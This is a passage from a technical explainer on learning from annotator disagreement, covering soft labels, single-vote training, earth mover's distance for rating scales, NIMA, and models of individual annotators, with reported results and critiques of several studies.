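| Gazelles, zebras and other unfamiliar types | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Training on soft labels improved accuracy slightly for every classifier and every test set, and it reduced cross-entropy much more. The models were far less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. Their second-ranked label also matched people's second choice about five percentage points more often.

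Some of this might come from any method that discourages certainty, whether or not it uses people's answers. To check, Peterson and colleagues trained the classifiers on ordinary CIFAR-10 data first and then continued training with several kinds of label. *Mixup* blends two images and their hard labels. "Category averages" are soft labels that are identical for every image in a category, so every cat gets the same small share of "dog". These are the cross-entropies for DenseNet, one of the eight classifiers:

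| Labels in the second stage | Against people's answers | Against the original labels | Against labels of newly collected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hard labels | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Category averages | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Soft label for each image | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| One randomly drawn vote per image, redrawn on each pass | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

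Much of the improvement for DenseNet came from discouraging certainty, since mixup used no votes and still reduced the cross-entropy against people's answers from 0.59 to 0.36. Training on each image's votes reduced it further but made the predictions slightly worse when measured against the original labels, because a model that gives "dog" a realistic 10% scores slightly worse whenever the original label is "cat".

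#### Adversarial attacks

"Robust" in the paper's title also refers to adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to make a classifier fail. The simpler of the two attacks that Peterson and colleagues tried changes every pixel once, in the direction that increases the loss. Under this attack, soft labels improved accuracy for five of the eight classifiers, left it the same for one and lowered it for two. Average accuracy rose from about 21% to 25%. Cross-entropy fell for all eight, often by about half.

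The stronger attack repeats such changes many times. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the classifiers trained on hard labels and 1% for those trained on soft labels. The loss rose more slowly with soft labels, which Peterson and colleagues take to mean that an attacker has to work much harder. Soft labels did make the attacked classifiers less confident in their mistakes, but an attacker who only wants wrong answers would succeed almost every time against either kind.

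### When soft labels beat hard labels

CIFAR-10H has unusually many votes per image and careful annotators. Uma and colleagues compared soft labels with other methods on six datasets, most of them less favourable. Five of the six have official labels for training, usually from experts. The researchers measured both accuracy against the official labels and how closely predictions matched the annotators' answers.

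The table shows accuracy first, then cross-entropy against the annotators' answers (lower is better). The model in the last column has two outputs, one trained on the official label and the other on the soft label.

| Task | Official label | Majority vote | Soft label | Official and soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in tweets | 89.1%; 3.35 | 78.1%; 2.58 | 79.8%; 1.36 | 90.1%; 1.38 |
| Relations in medical sentences | 84.9%; 0.57 | 75.2%; 0.52 | 75.6%; 0.31 | 85.4%; 0.57 |
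| Does one sentence follow from another? | 61.4%; 0.77 | 60.7%; 0.79 | 60.9%; 0.74 | 61.4%; 0.79 |
| Scenes (LabelMe) | 97.2%; 5.16 | 80.2%; 3.07 | 84.7%; 1.64 | 96.8%; 1.64 |
| Small pictures (CIFAR-10H) | 65.6%; 2.61 | 65.3%; 2.63 | 66.5%; 1.11 | 62.3%; 4.03 |

Soft labels beat the majority vote on both measures in all five rows, although some of the differences in accuracy were too small to matter. They also came closer to the annotators' answers than official labels did on all five tasks, but they were clearly less accurate than official labels on three tasks and significantly more accurate only on CIFAR-10H.

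The gap on LabelMe, 97.2% against 84.7%, is weaker evidence against soft labels than it looks, because the test measures agreement with the same experts who supplied the training labels, and the categories overlap, as the photograph of a "tall building" in the "inside city" category showed. When Uma and colleagues merged the eight categories into three that overlap much less, the majority vote matched the official label for 95% of images, 18 points more than before. The model trained on official labels had learned where the experts drew boundaries that the category names don't explain. A developer who needs those exact boundaries should train on the experts' labels, or on both expert and soft labels.

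Uma and colleagues also tested the common advice to drop items on which annotators disagree. They removed training items with below-average agreement and trained on majority votes for the rest. Accuracy fell from 90.7% to 68.5% on Phrase Detectives and from 60.7% to 54.8% on the sentence pairs. Models trained on official labels also did worse after the removal, falling from 89.1% to 79.8% on the tweets. Removal helped only on LabelMe, where the majority-vote model's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 86.1%. Models apparently learn something from difficult items even when the labels are doubtful, and the test set still contains such items.

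#### Turning votes into targets

The best way to calculate the soft label depended on the dataset. Plain vote shares worked best on CIFAR-10H, while applying softmax to the vote counts worked best on the tweets and LabelMe, by about one percentage point in each case. Softmax exaggerated the majority's lead in the earlier example with ten votes, but it can shrink the lead when there are fewer votes. One word in the tweets had five votes, two for one part of speech and one each for three others. Softmax reduced the leading answer's share from 40% to 31% and gave 4% to each of the eight parts of speech that nobody had chosen, including the official answer.

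On Phrase Detectives, the best soft labels came from MACE, the model that estimates each annotator's reliability. Training on them gave 92.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for plain vote shares. The dataset has many annotator errors, so giving less weight to unreliable annotators improved the labels.

Uma and colleagues chose relatively objective tasks, so none of these six datasets measures taste or offence. Even the blurriest picture in CIFAR-10H has a correct answer, such as cat or deer. The results support soft labels for uncertain perception and ambiguous language, but they don't show whether a model can learn how people disagree about beauty.

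#### A newer comparison that includes politeness

*Distributions In, Distributions Out*, by researchers at Microsoft, comes a little closer to subjective questions. The researchers used sentence pairs labeled by 100 annotators each, politeness ratings from about seven annotators per text, and 1,103 CIFAR-10H images that they had selected to include many difficult ones. They used existing models to convert each text or image into a list of numbers, and trained only a small network on top. The soft-label and hard-label versions had the same design. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each version and repeated every comparison ten times.

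| Dataset | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, hard labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (ChaosNLI) | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% |
| Difficult CIFAR-10H images | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% |

Accuracy improved on the sentence pairs and did not change significantly on the other two datasets. KL divergence fell on all three, and the differences are too consistent across the ten runs to be due to chance. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but its own figures show that reduction only for the images, and the average across the three datasets is about 20%.

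Soft labels also made the models' uncertainty follow people's disagreement more closely. The correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the annotators' answers rose from 0.13 to 0.28 on the sentence pairs and from 0.35 to 0.49 on the images. A correlation of 0.28 still means that the model is a poor guide to which sentence pairs people disagree about.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* argues that soft labels already help with about seven votes per item and help more with 100. The entropy correlations fit this claim, but KL divergence fell slightly more on politeness than on the sentence pairs. The three datasets differ in topic, number of answers and type of disagreement, so they can't show how much the number of votes matters. The comparison also leaves out simple methods of correcting an overconfident model after training, which might have achieved part of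 the same reduction in KL divergence.

### Delivering the votes one at a time

A team can train a model on the distribution of answers without calculating soft labels. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) studied two ways of doing this. The first randomly picks one of each image's votes at the start of every *epoch* (a pass through the training data) and uses it as the hard label for that epoch. The second shuffles each image's votes once, then cycles through them, one per epoch.

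A single vote for answer y gives the gradient q − e, where e has a 1 for answer y and 0 for the others. For the image with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a model that already predicts these shares gets one of three gradients:

| Vote | How often | Gradient (yes, unsure, no) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | −0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Unsure | 30% | 0.6, −0.7, 0.1 |
| No | 10% | 0.6, 0.3, −0.9 |

Each vote moves the prediction towards that vote's answer, but the weighted average of the three gradients is zero. In general, the average gradient over randomly drawn votes is q − p, the same as for a soft label, and the average loss is also the same. Using single votes only adds noise to the training steps, which increases the expected squared length of the gradient by 1 − Σ pₖ². This increase is 0 for an image on which everyone agrees and 0.54 for this one, so the noise is concentrated on images that people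 disagree about.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested this on CIFAR-10H, using 8,000 of the images for training and 2,000 for testing. With all the votes, the random-vote method and soft labels performed almost identically over ten runs, with cross-entropies of 0.505 and 0.510 against the annotators' answers and accuracy of about 87% for both. Training on majority votes gave a cross-entropy of 0.728 and an accuracy of 86%. Peterson and colleagues' earlier results for randomly drawn votes were consistent with these.

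When the researchers replaced each image's votes with those of another image, accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The model has to be trained on information about which images people disagree on, and adding general uncertainty to the labels does not replace that information.

The votes also need to change often. Keeping each random vote for five epochs instead of one raised the cross-entropy from 0.503 to 0.546, and 50 epochs raised it to 0.669. Training lasted 200 epochs, so keeping each vote for 50 meant using only four votes per image, each for long enough for the model to memorise it.

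#### With fewer votes

The researchers then simulated smaller datasets by drawing 5 to 50 votes per image from the full distribution. The table shows the cross-entropy against the answers of all the annotators, averaged over five runs:

| Votes per image | Soft labels | Random vote each epoch | Cycling through the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
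| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Single votes did better in every row, as did a second version of the cycling method that used a different order, but none of these twelve differences is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. With only five runs, even a method that does better in all five can't get a p-value below 0.03, which is too high for twelve comparisons.

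The soft-label result was worse with 50 votes than with 25, although more votes should help. The difference, 0.024, is about as large as some of the apparent advantages of single votes, so five runs may be too few to measure effects of this size.

Single votes might help because the changing labels make it harder for a model to memorise the exact shares from a small sample. Consistent with this, the advantage tended to be larger for images whose small sample was further from the full distribution, but the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16). Gheibi and Ghazizadeh acknowledge that they used one small dataset and one type of classifier, and that randomly removing votes may not reproduce a dataset that had few annotators to begin with.

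For now, the main advantage of single votes is that they work with any training program that accepts hard labels and can change them between epochs.

### Ratings on an ordered scale

Cross-entropy treats "poor", "fair" and "good" as unrelated categories, like cat, ship and truck. Suppose everyone gives an image a 3. One model predicts 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another predicts 3 or 1 with equal probability. The second model's wrong answer is twice as far from 3, but both models get a loss of 0.69 nats because cross-entropy depends only on the probability they assigned to 3.

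The *earth mover's distance* accounts for how far apart answers are. It treats the predicted distribution as piles of earth along the scale and measures the least work needed to turn them into the annotators' distribution, where work is the amount of earth times the number of steps it moves. Half the earth has to move one step for the first model and two steps for the second, so the distances are 0.5 and 1.

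On an ordered scale, nobody has to search for the cheapest way to move the earth. It is enough to add up the differences between the two *cumulative* distributions, which give the share of ratings at or below each point. Here is the calculation for the divided image from the beginning, with half 2s and half 4s, and a model that predicts all 3s:

| Share at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
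| Annotators | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The differences add up to 1, since every rating is one step away from where the model predicted it. The predicted mean is correct, so a model trained only on mean opinion scores would get no penalty.

A low distance is good evidence that the predicted distribution is right, but a high one doesn't show whether the mean, the spread or both are wrong. Predicting all 2s or all 4s for this image also gives a distance of 1, because half the probability has to move two steps. A team that reports the distance should therefore also report the errors in the mean and the standard deviation.

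#### Why the squared version is common in training

Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016), in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, used a version of the earth mover's distance that squares the differences between the cumulative shares. They tested it on 9,458 photographs whose beauty scores they divided into ten ordered bins. Networks trained with this loss ranked the test photographs better than networks trained with cross-entropy or trained to predict the score directly. An average of eight of them beat an earlier model trained on 11 extra labels per photograph, including colour harmony. But each photograph had a single score as its target, so the experiment supports using the order of the scale but doesn't test whether the loss helps a model learn disagreement.

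Squaring makes the loss easier to minimise with standard methods. It also matters if a team delivers its votes one at a time. Suppose 60% of annotators give an image a 2 and 40% give it a 4. If the loss compares the prediction with one vote at a time, the average losses are:

| Prediction | Plain distance | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| All 2s | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% 2s and 40% 4s | 0.96 | 0.48 |

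A model trained with the plain distance gets the lowest average loss by predicting only the median rating and ignoring the minority. Squaring the differences avoids this, because the true distribution then has the lowest average loss, as it does with cross-entropy.

### From NIMA to later image-quality models

In *NIMA* (2017), Talebi and Milanfar of Google applied this approach to photographs. They started with networks that could already recognise objects and replaced the last layer with ten outputs, one for each rating from 1 to 10. Softmax turned these outputs into a distribution, and training minimised the earth mover's distance, with squared differences, between this distribution and that of the human ratings.

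Their main dataset, AVA, has about 255,000 photographs from online contests. Amateur photographers rated them, with about 200 ratings per photograph, so the target distributions are far more precise than those in most datasets. The best NIMA network achieved these correlations on photographs that it had not seen:

| What the model predicted | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 0.636 | 0.612 |
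| Standard deviation of the ratings | 0.233 | 0.218 |

The predicted means accounted for about 40% of the variation in the real means, but the predicted standard deviations accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the real standard deviations. The network learned fairly well which photographs people like, but little about which ones they disagree on. A shortage of ratings is unlikely to be the main reason, because with 200 ratings the random error in a typical standard deviation is only about 0.07 points, while the examples in the paper range from 1.04 to 2.15. Talebi and Milanfar point to unconventional subjects and styles, which tend to get more varied ratings and may be hard to recognise from the image.

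The average earth mover's distance hides this weakness. Talebi and Milanfar report an average of 0.050 after dividing by the number of points on the scale, which equals a movement of half a point per rating. The ratings of most AVA photographs form a single, roughly bell-shaped peak near the middle of the scale, so a model can come fairly close to them by predicting the mean well and giving every photograph much the same spread.

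Talebi and Milanfar also report that learning the distribution gives better predictions of the mean. Their model's rank correlation was 0.612, compared with 0.558 for an earlier model trained to rank photographs. The earlier model used an older network, which may account for some or all of the difference. A fair test would train the same network once on distributions and once on means.

On a second dataset, of 3,000 images with distortions such as noise and compression, NIMA's best correlations were 0.94 for the mean and 0.56 for the standard deviation. These results are less informative about disagreement because the dataset provides only a mean and a standard deviation for each image, and the researchers had to construct plausible distributions from those two numbers. The scores also count how often an image was chosen over another in a pair. A model can't learn from this data whether one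 group liked an image and another disliked it.

*Image Aesthetics Prediction Using Multiple Patches Preserving the Original Aspect Ratio* (2020) kept NIMA's loss, which compares predictions with the full distribution of ratings, but changed the network's input. NIMA resizes every photograph to a square, which can distort the composition that people were rating. The later model instead cuts several patches from the photograph at its original proportions.

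Models that learn a distribution are often still used to produce a single score. Talebi and Milanfar used NIMA's predicted mean to rank photographs and to choose settings for photo-editing software, in one case from 726 combinations of detail, shadow and brightness. A user who wanted to avoid pictures that some people hate could have used the predicted share of 1 and 2 ratings instead, although that share is less trustworthy than the mean because NIMA predicts spread poorly.

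### Where soft labels fall short

A soft label based on few votes is only a rough estimate of how people's answers are split. Over thousands of similar images, the sampling errors largely cancel out, and the model can learn a split close to the true one. The errors cancel out less well for images with few similar examples, which may also be the ones that divide people most. A large network can also memorise the errors if it trains for too long.

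Collecting more data does not remove the error caused by careless answers. If one annotator in ten clicks at random on the question about artefacts, the expected shares change from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 57%, 30% and 12%, however many annotators there are. A model trained on this soft label would learn the random clicks as if they were opinions. Weighting annotators by their estimated reliability helped on Phrase Detectives, but on questions of taste it can also suppress consistent minority opinions. Attention items, repeated questions and written reasons are safer ways to identify careless annotators.

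The shares also depend on who took part. If the groups in a dataset such as DIVE need reweighting, a team has to do it before training, because nobody can use the predictions of a model trained on one distribution to work out how a different mix of annotators would have answered.

A soft label also doesn't show whether an even split comes from people with firm, opposing tastes or from people with no clear preference. A developer could serve opposing tastes by showing different images to different users, but the choice of image hardly matters if people have no clear preference.

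Separate soft labels for each aspect lose even more information. Suppose five of ten annotators like an image's colours and five like its composition. These could be the same five people, in which case half the annotators like both, or two groups with no overlap, in which case nobody does. The soft labels are 50% for each aspect either way, so a model trained on them can't predict whether anyone would be happy with the whole image. To learn that, it needs data that records which annotator gave which answers.

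## Modelling individual annotators

If a dataset records who gave each answer, a team can use it to train an *annotator-aware model*, which predicts what a particular annotator would say about a new item. The team can then count the predicted answers of any annotators it chooses, or show each user the images they are likely to enjoy. This method needs more answers per person than soft labels do, and it only works if people differ in lasting ways.

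In *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), two doctors grading the same retinal photograph for diabetic eye disease gave the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who saw the same photograph again repeated their own grade 70.7% of the time. By the rough estimate used earlier for repeated labels, about 15 of the 45 percentage points of disagreement come from lasting differences between doctors, the only part of the disagreement that can help a model tell one doctor from another.

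### One output per annotator

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, start with a shared *encoder*, a network that turns each text into a list of numbers hᵢ. Each annotator j has their own output layer, or *head*, which turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢⱼ = softmax(Wⱼhᵢ + bⱼ)

The loss adds up the cross-entropy for every answer that exists:

L = −Σᵢ Σⱼ log pᵢⱼ(yᵢⱼ)

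Here yᵢⱼ is annotator j's answer to item i, and the inner sum includes only the annotators who judged that item, so nobody has to label every item. The encoder is trained on all the answers, but each annotator's head is trained only on that annotator's answers.

Suppose the encoder produces two numbers, one for swearing and one for threats. The first annotator's head weights both by 2, while the second's weights swearing by 0 and threats by 2. Both heads then subtract 1. For a friendly comment with a swear word, the encoder outputs 1 for swearing and 0 for threats, so the heads' results are 1 and −1. A sigmoid converts these to a 73% chance that the first annotator calls the comment offensive and a 27% chance that the second does.

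Davani and colleagues tested this on seven yes/no tasks. The first was to detect hate speech in 27,665 social media posts. Eighteen annotators labelled the posts, with about three answers per post. For each post, Davani and colleagues compared the majority of the 18 predicted answers with the majority of the real ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that the real majority called hateful, *recall* is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged, and *F1* combines the two and is high only when both are high.

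| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority votes | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 21 minutes |
| A complete model for each annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158 minutes |
| Shared encoder, one yes/no output each | 66.0 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 23 minutes |
| Shared encoder, one head each | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22 minutes |

Sharing the encoder was faster and more accurate than training 18 complete models, some of which had few examples to learn from. The evidence that the heads beat the majority-vote model is weaker. For a yes/no question, the last two designs can represent the same predictions, because a softmax over two outputs depends only on the difference between them. Yet their F1 scores differ by 2.6 points, more than the 2.2 points between the heads and the majority-vote model, so details of the training may explain both gaps.

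The other six tasks were to detect anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise in online comments from the GoEmotions dataset, which has 82 annotators. The heads did better than majority-vote training on two emotions and worse on four, and their average F1 was 45.2, compared with 46.0 for majority-vote training. Many annotators had labelled too few comments, and some had no positive examples of an emotion. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four emotions, but both methods had an average F1 of 45.3.

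### A layer on top of a shared classifier

Rodrigues and Pereira (2017), in *Deep Learning from Crowds*, place the personal part of the model later. A shared classifier first produces one set of class probabilities σ for the image. A *crowd layer* then converts these into each annotator's expected answers:

oⱼ = softmax(Wⱼσ)

In one experiment, five simulated annotators sorted pictures of cats and dogs. One labelled 90% of the dogs correctly but also labelled 80% of the cats as dogs. A matrix with the row (2.2, 1.4) for the answer "dog" and (0, 0) for the answer "cat" reproduces this behaviour. When the shared classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1, the softmax of 2.2 and 0 gives the annotator a 90% chance of answering "dog". When it gives "cat" a probability of 1, the softmax of 1.4 and 0 makes that chance 80%.

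The layer plays much the same role as Dawid and Skene's confusion matrices, but the network learns it through ordinary training rather than by alternating between two steps. Each matrix starts as the identity matrix, so that the shared output remains an estimate of the true class. After training, Rodrigues and Pereira remove the crowd layer and use only the shared classifier. They report that their method matched or beat more complicated ones on image classification, text ratings and finding names in text.

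The design suits questions that have a right answer, but it models taste poorly. For a yes/no question, the shared output contains only one independent number, the probability of "yes". As that number rises, each annotator's predicted probability of "yes" can only move steadily in one direction, so the model must rank all images in the same order for everyone, or in exactly the reverse order. It cannot represent both an annotator who likes plain posters with large lettering and one who likes colourful posters with no text. Separate heads can capture both tastes because each head receives everything the encoder extracts from the image.

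Guan and colleagues trained a separate head for each of the 31 doctors in their dataset, then learned one weight per doctor in a second stage to combine the predictions. For every training image, the target is the average grade from the doctors who graded it, and the prediction is a weighted average of the predictions from the other doctors' heads. Images that a doctor never graded therefore help to set that doctor's weight. A head whose mistakes differ from the others' can get a high weight, because averaging cancels such mistakes.

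The baseline was the same network trained on soft labels, the average of the doctors' grades. It chose the wrong one of five grades for 23.83% of test images. Modelling the doctors separately and weighting them reduced the error and worked best of the five designs tested, ahead of two whose weights changed from image to image. Individual models therefore beat soft labels in a direct comparison, but on a medical question with one accepted answer, which three retinal specialists had settled by discussion for each test image.

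### Annotator embeddings

A separate head has many parameters. The encoder in the language model that Davani and colleagues used outputs 768 numbers, so a head for a yes/no question has 1,538 parameters, a lot to learn from an annotator with 40 labels. An *embedding* instead describes each annotator by a list of numbers, which one shared network takes as input along with the item.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, use two kinds. An *annotator embedding* aⱼ is a list of numbers that the model learns for each person. An *annotation embedding* nⱼ summarises how often the person used each answer. The model learns a list of numbers eₗ for each possible answer l and averages them in proportion to the person's use of those answers:

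nⱼ = Σₗ sⱼₗ eₗ

where sⱼₗ is the share of annotator j's other answers that were l. The model multiplies an embedding by a weight that depends on both the text and the person, then adds it to the numbers that represent the text. For the annotator embedding, with t for the average of the text's word representations and c for the position from which the model classifies, this is

α = (Wₜt) · (Wₐaⱼ)

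new c = c + α aⱼ

The weight allows someone's habits to matter for one text and hardly at all for another.

The table shows how often a medium-sized language model, BERT base, predicted an individual annotator's exact answer on texts not in the training data. The percentages are averages over ten runs.

| Task | Annotators | Labels each | Text only | With annotator embedding | With annotation embedding | With both |
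|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 819 | 60 | 75.1 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| Emotions | 82 | 2,361 | 63.0 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
| Which text is funnier? | 1,059 | 133 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Does the speaker believe it? | 496 | 24 | 40.8 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 41 | 47.1 | 60.2 | 62.9 | 64.6 |

The largest improvement was on sentiment, where annotators had only 41 labels each on average. Most of it came from the annotation embedding, which captures how often each person chose labels such as "very negative" or "neutral", but not which texts they liked. These frequencies may reflect a habit of using the scale rather than a particular view of the texts, but they help predict the person's next rating either way.

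The emotion data come from the same source as Davani and colleagues' six tasks, where heads brought no average gain. The two studies differ in their set-ups and in what they scored. Davani and colleagues scored the majority answer, in which individual differences largely cancel out, while Deng and colleagues scored each person's own answer. An annotator-aware model is most useful when the individual answers matter.

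How the model receives the annotator's identity also affects accuracy. Writing the annotator's code in front of the text lowered BERT base's accuracy on all five tasks; on sentiment, for example, it fell from 47.1% to 39.2%. Larger language models did not reliably do better than smaller ones on these datasets.

### Borrowing from other annotators

*Partial pooling* starts each annotator's estimate at the average across annotators and moves it toward that annotator's own answers as they accumulate. It is a compromise between modelling each annotator separately, which makes a few unusual answers look like a lasting preference, and treating all annotators as the same, which hides that some are strict.

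The simplest version estimates how much higher or lower than others an annotator rates. If their n ratings are on average d points above the general prediction, the estimate is

correction = n / (n + k) × d, where k = variance within a person / variance between people

Suppose each person's ratings vary around their own standard with a variance of 1, and standards vary between people with a variance of 0.25, so k is 4. Someone who rates images one point higher than others gets a correction of 0.5 after four ratings and 0.9 after 36. Someone with no ratings gets the general prediction. If people's standards barely differ, k is large and the correction stays small until a person has given many ratings.

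Xu and Jurgens find that most models of annotator disagreement, including the most successful, use some form of partial pooling. Some assume that all annotators' parameters come from a common distribution, as in this formula. Others learn which annotators are similar and use each person's answers to help predict those of similar people. Models with a shared encoder and a separate head for each annotator also pool part of what they learn, but each head still learns from only one person's labels.

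*Personalised image aesthetics*, the task of predicting how much a particular user will like a photograph, suits this approach because a new user may rate only a handful of pictures. A constant correction is not enough here. It makes a generous user's predicted ratings higher but leaves the order of the photographs the same, so every user would get the same recommendations. The correction has to depend on the photograph:

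rating = general score(i) + uⱼ · hᵢ

Here hᵢ describes features such as colour and composition, and uⱼ is the extra weight that user j gives them. Training penalises large values of uⱼ, which keeps predictions close to the general score until the user's ratings justify a difference.

#### QuMAB and missing labels

*QuMAB* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate form of pooling on images and video. The model learns a *query* for each annotator, a list of numbers that determines how much weight it gives each part of an image for that person. It first combines information across the queries using self-attention, so that it can use similarities between annotators. It then uses each query to extract information from the image, and a separate classifier predicts that person's answer.

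For one new dataset, ten annotators of different ages, genders and locations rated five aspects of 4,300 city photographs on a six-point scale. For another, 13 annotators chose the emotion shown in clips from films and television series. The table shows the average accuracy for individual annotators. The simple model has the same image encoder and separate classifiers but no queries. PADL is an earlier model that fits a bell curve to each annotator's preferences.

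| What people judged | Simple model | PADL | QuMAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness of a street scene | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Healthiness | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Safety | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Liveliness | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Orderliness | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Emotion in a video clip | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Removing self-attention lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, which is good evidence that learning from other annotators helps. When Zhang and colleagues deleted 40% of the labels at random, QuMAB's accuracy fell by about a fifth on average, and PADL's by more than a quarter.

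The video result is less impressive than its average suggests. QuMAB predicted the answers of ten annotators, who had labelled about 1,000 clips each, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.95. For the other three, who had labelled over 5,000 clips each, its accuracy was only 0.40 to 0.61. More labels should make a person easier to predict, so the ten probably judged easier clips or gave less varied answers. In the street ratings, accuracy for happiness also varied by annotator, from 0.51 to 0.94, and someone who nearly always gives the same answer is easy to predict. None of the comparison models predicts each person's most common answer, so it is hard to know how much QuMAB learned about which images people like.

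Zhang and colleagues also show which parts of a picture each annotator's query gives weight to. In one picture, the queries for five annotators gave weight to a dog, and those five rated the scene as happier than the others did. Attention to the dog is a plausible explanation for their ratings, but the researchers did not record where anyone looked.

A more practical use is to fill in missing answers. Zhang and colleagues hid 40% of the answers in the test data and took the majority of the rest. For happiness, this majority matched the majority of all the answers on 92% of images, and adding QuMAB's predictions for the hidden answers raised the figure to 95%. For the video clips, adding the predictions raised it from 81% to 88%.

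### Groups found in the answers

A team can also model a few groups of like-minded annotators instead of every person. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, form the groups from the answers alone, so they need no personal information:

1. For every pair of annotators, calculate how well they agree, corrected for chance, on the items that both judged.
2. Put annotators who agree with each other into the same cluster.
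3. Take a majority vote within each cluster, and treat the cluster as if it were one annotator.
4. Train a model to predict each cluster's answer, and take the majority of the predictions.

The researchers collected 40 datasets in 18 languages on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In most of them the same few people had labelled everything, so there was nothing to cluster. They compared clusters with individual annotators on the other 15. These are the averages over those datasets of the macro-F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the different answers:

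| Design | Individual annotators | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 51.8 | 61.4 |
| Shared encoder, one layer of outputs | 54.9 | 65.0 |
| Shared encoder, separate heads | 57.2 | 64.1 |

Training on majority votes gave an average of 52.7. Clusters did better than individuals in all three designs, probably because each cluster has more labels to learn from. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one annotator labelled 7,982 texts and another only 676.

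The advantage over majority votes is smaller than it looks, because some of the majority-vote models appear to have failed to train. On Mozambican Portuguese sentiment, where 66% of the texts are neutral, the majority-vote model scored 26.5, exactly what a model would get by always answering "neutral". Its scores on Nigerian Pidgin sentiment and English hate speech are also within 0.2 points of what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Without these three datasets, the averages are 57.7 for majority votes, 60.7 for individual heads and 63.6 for cluster heads.

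Belay and colleagues measured success only by agreement with the original majority vote. Their results therefore don't show whether the clusters preserve minority opinions, which was a reason for modelling annotators. The majority vote within each cluster removes some of these opinions before training starts. The number of clusters, three or five, also comes from the number of answers per item, not from how many schools of thought the annotators had.

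### When soft labels are enough

Some teams only want to know which items people will disagree on, for example to send those items to a moderator. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of finding such items. Four annotators had marked which human values, such as achievement or personal security, lay behind political and social arguments. One approach predicted each annotator's answer and flagged an argument if the predictions differed. The other learned directly from examples of agreement and disagreement.

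Direct prediction had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.80, depending on the model. Predicting the annotators first gave 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 for random guessing. The comparison favours direct prediction somewhat, because Homayounirad and colleagues could balance its training data with paraphrased examples, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Part of the problem is that the method turns each prediction into a yes or a no. Suppose each of the four annotators has a 30% chance of saying "yes", independently of the others. The best single prediction for each of them is "no", so the method predicts that all four will agree. But the chance that they do is only 0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴, or about 25%. A team that uses individual predictions to estimate disagreement should therefore keep the probabilities.

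Predicting each annotator's answers may add nothing if the goal is only to estimate disagreement. In Davani and colleagues' hate speech data, the variation between the predicted answers tracked real disagreement better than the confidence of a majority-vote model did. However, a model trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well as their two models with a shared encoder. Soft labels and direct prediction also take fewer resources. Individual models are worth the extra resources when a team needs to predict particular people's answers, fill in missing ones or change the mix of annotators later.

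### Demographic inputs

A model can also take an annotator's age, gender or ethnicity as input, which lets it predict how someone who has never labelled anything would label an item.

The evidence on whether demographic inputs help is mixed, as it was in Ivey and colleagues' experiments with group labels. Xu and Jurgens count several models that use these inputs among the most successful, but they also cite a 2023 finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that the inputs may add little. Other work they survey suggests that moral values affect what people find offensive more than geographic or cultural background does.

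In 2025, Orlikowski and colleagues trained large language models on annotators' answers together with their demographic details. According to Xu and Jurgens, the models appeared to rely more on signals specific to each annotator than on patterns that held for whole groups. This can happen because a combination of attributes may be enough to identify one person, so a model could memorise individuals while appearing to learn about groups. In DIVE, each combination of age, gender and ethnicity contains only about 21 people. Adding four levels of education and three political leanings would make 360 combinations, with fewer than two people in each on average.

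To check whether demographic attributes help the model, a team can test it on new people with the same attributes, or shuffle the attributes among annotators before training. It should also compare four versions of the model, whose inputs are the item alone, the item plus demographics, the item plus the annotator's code, and all three. If the version with all three predicts no better than the one with the item and code, demographics add nothing useful once the model can identify the annotator.

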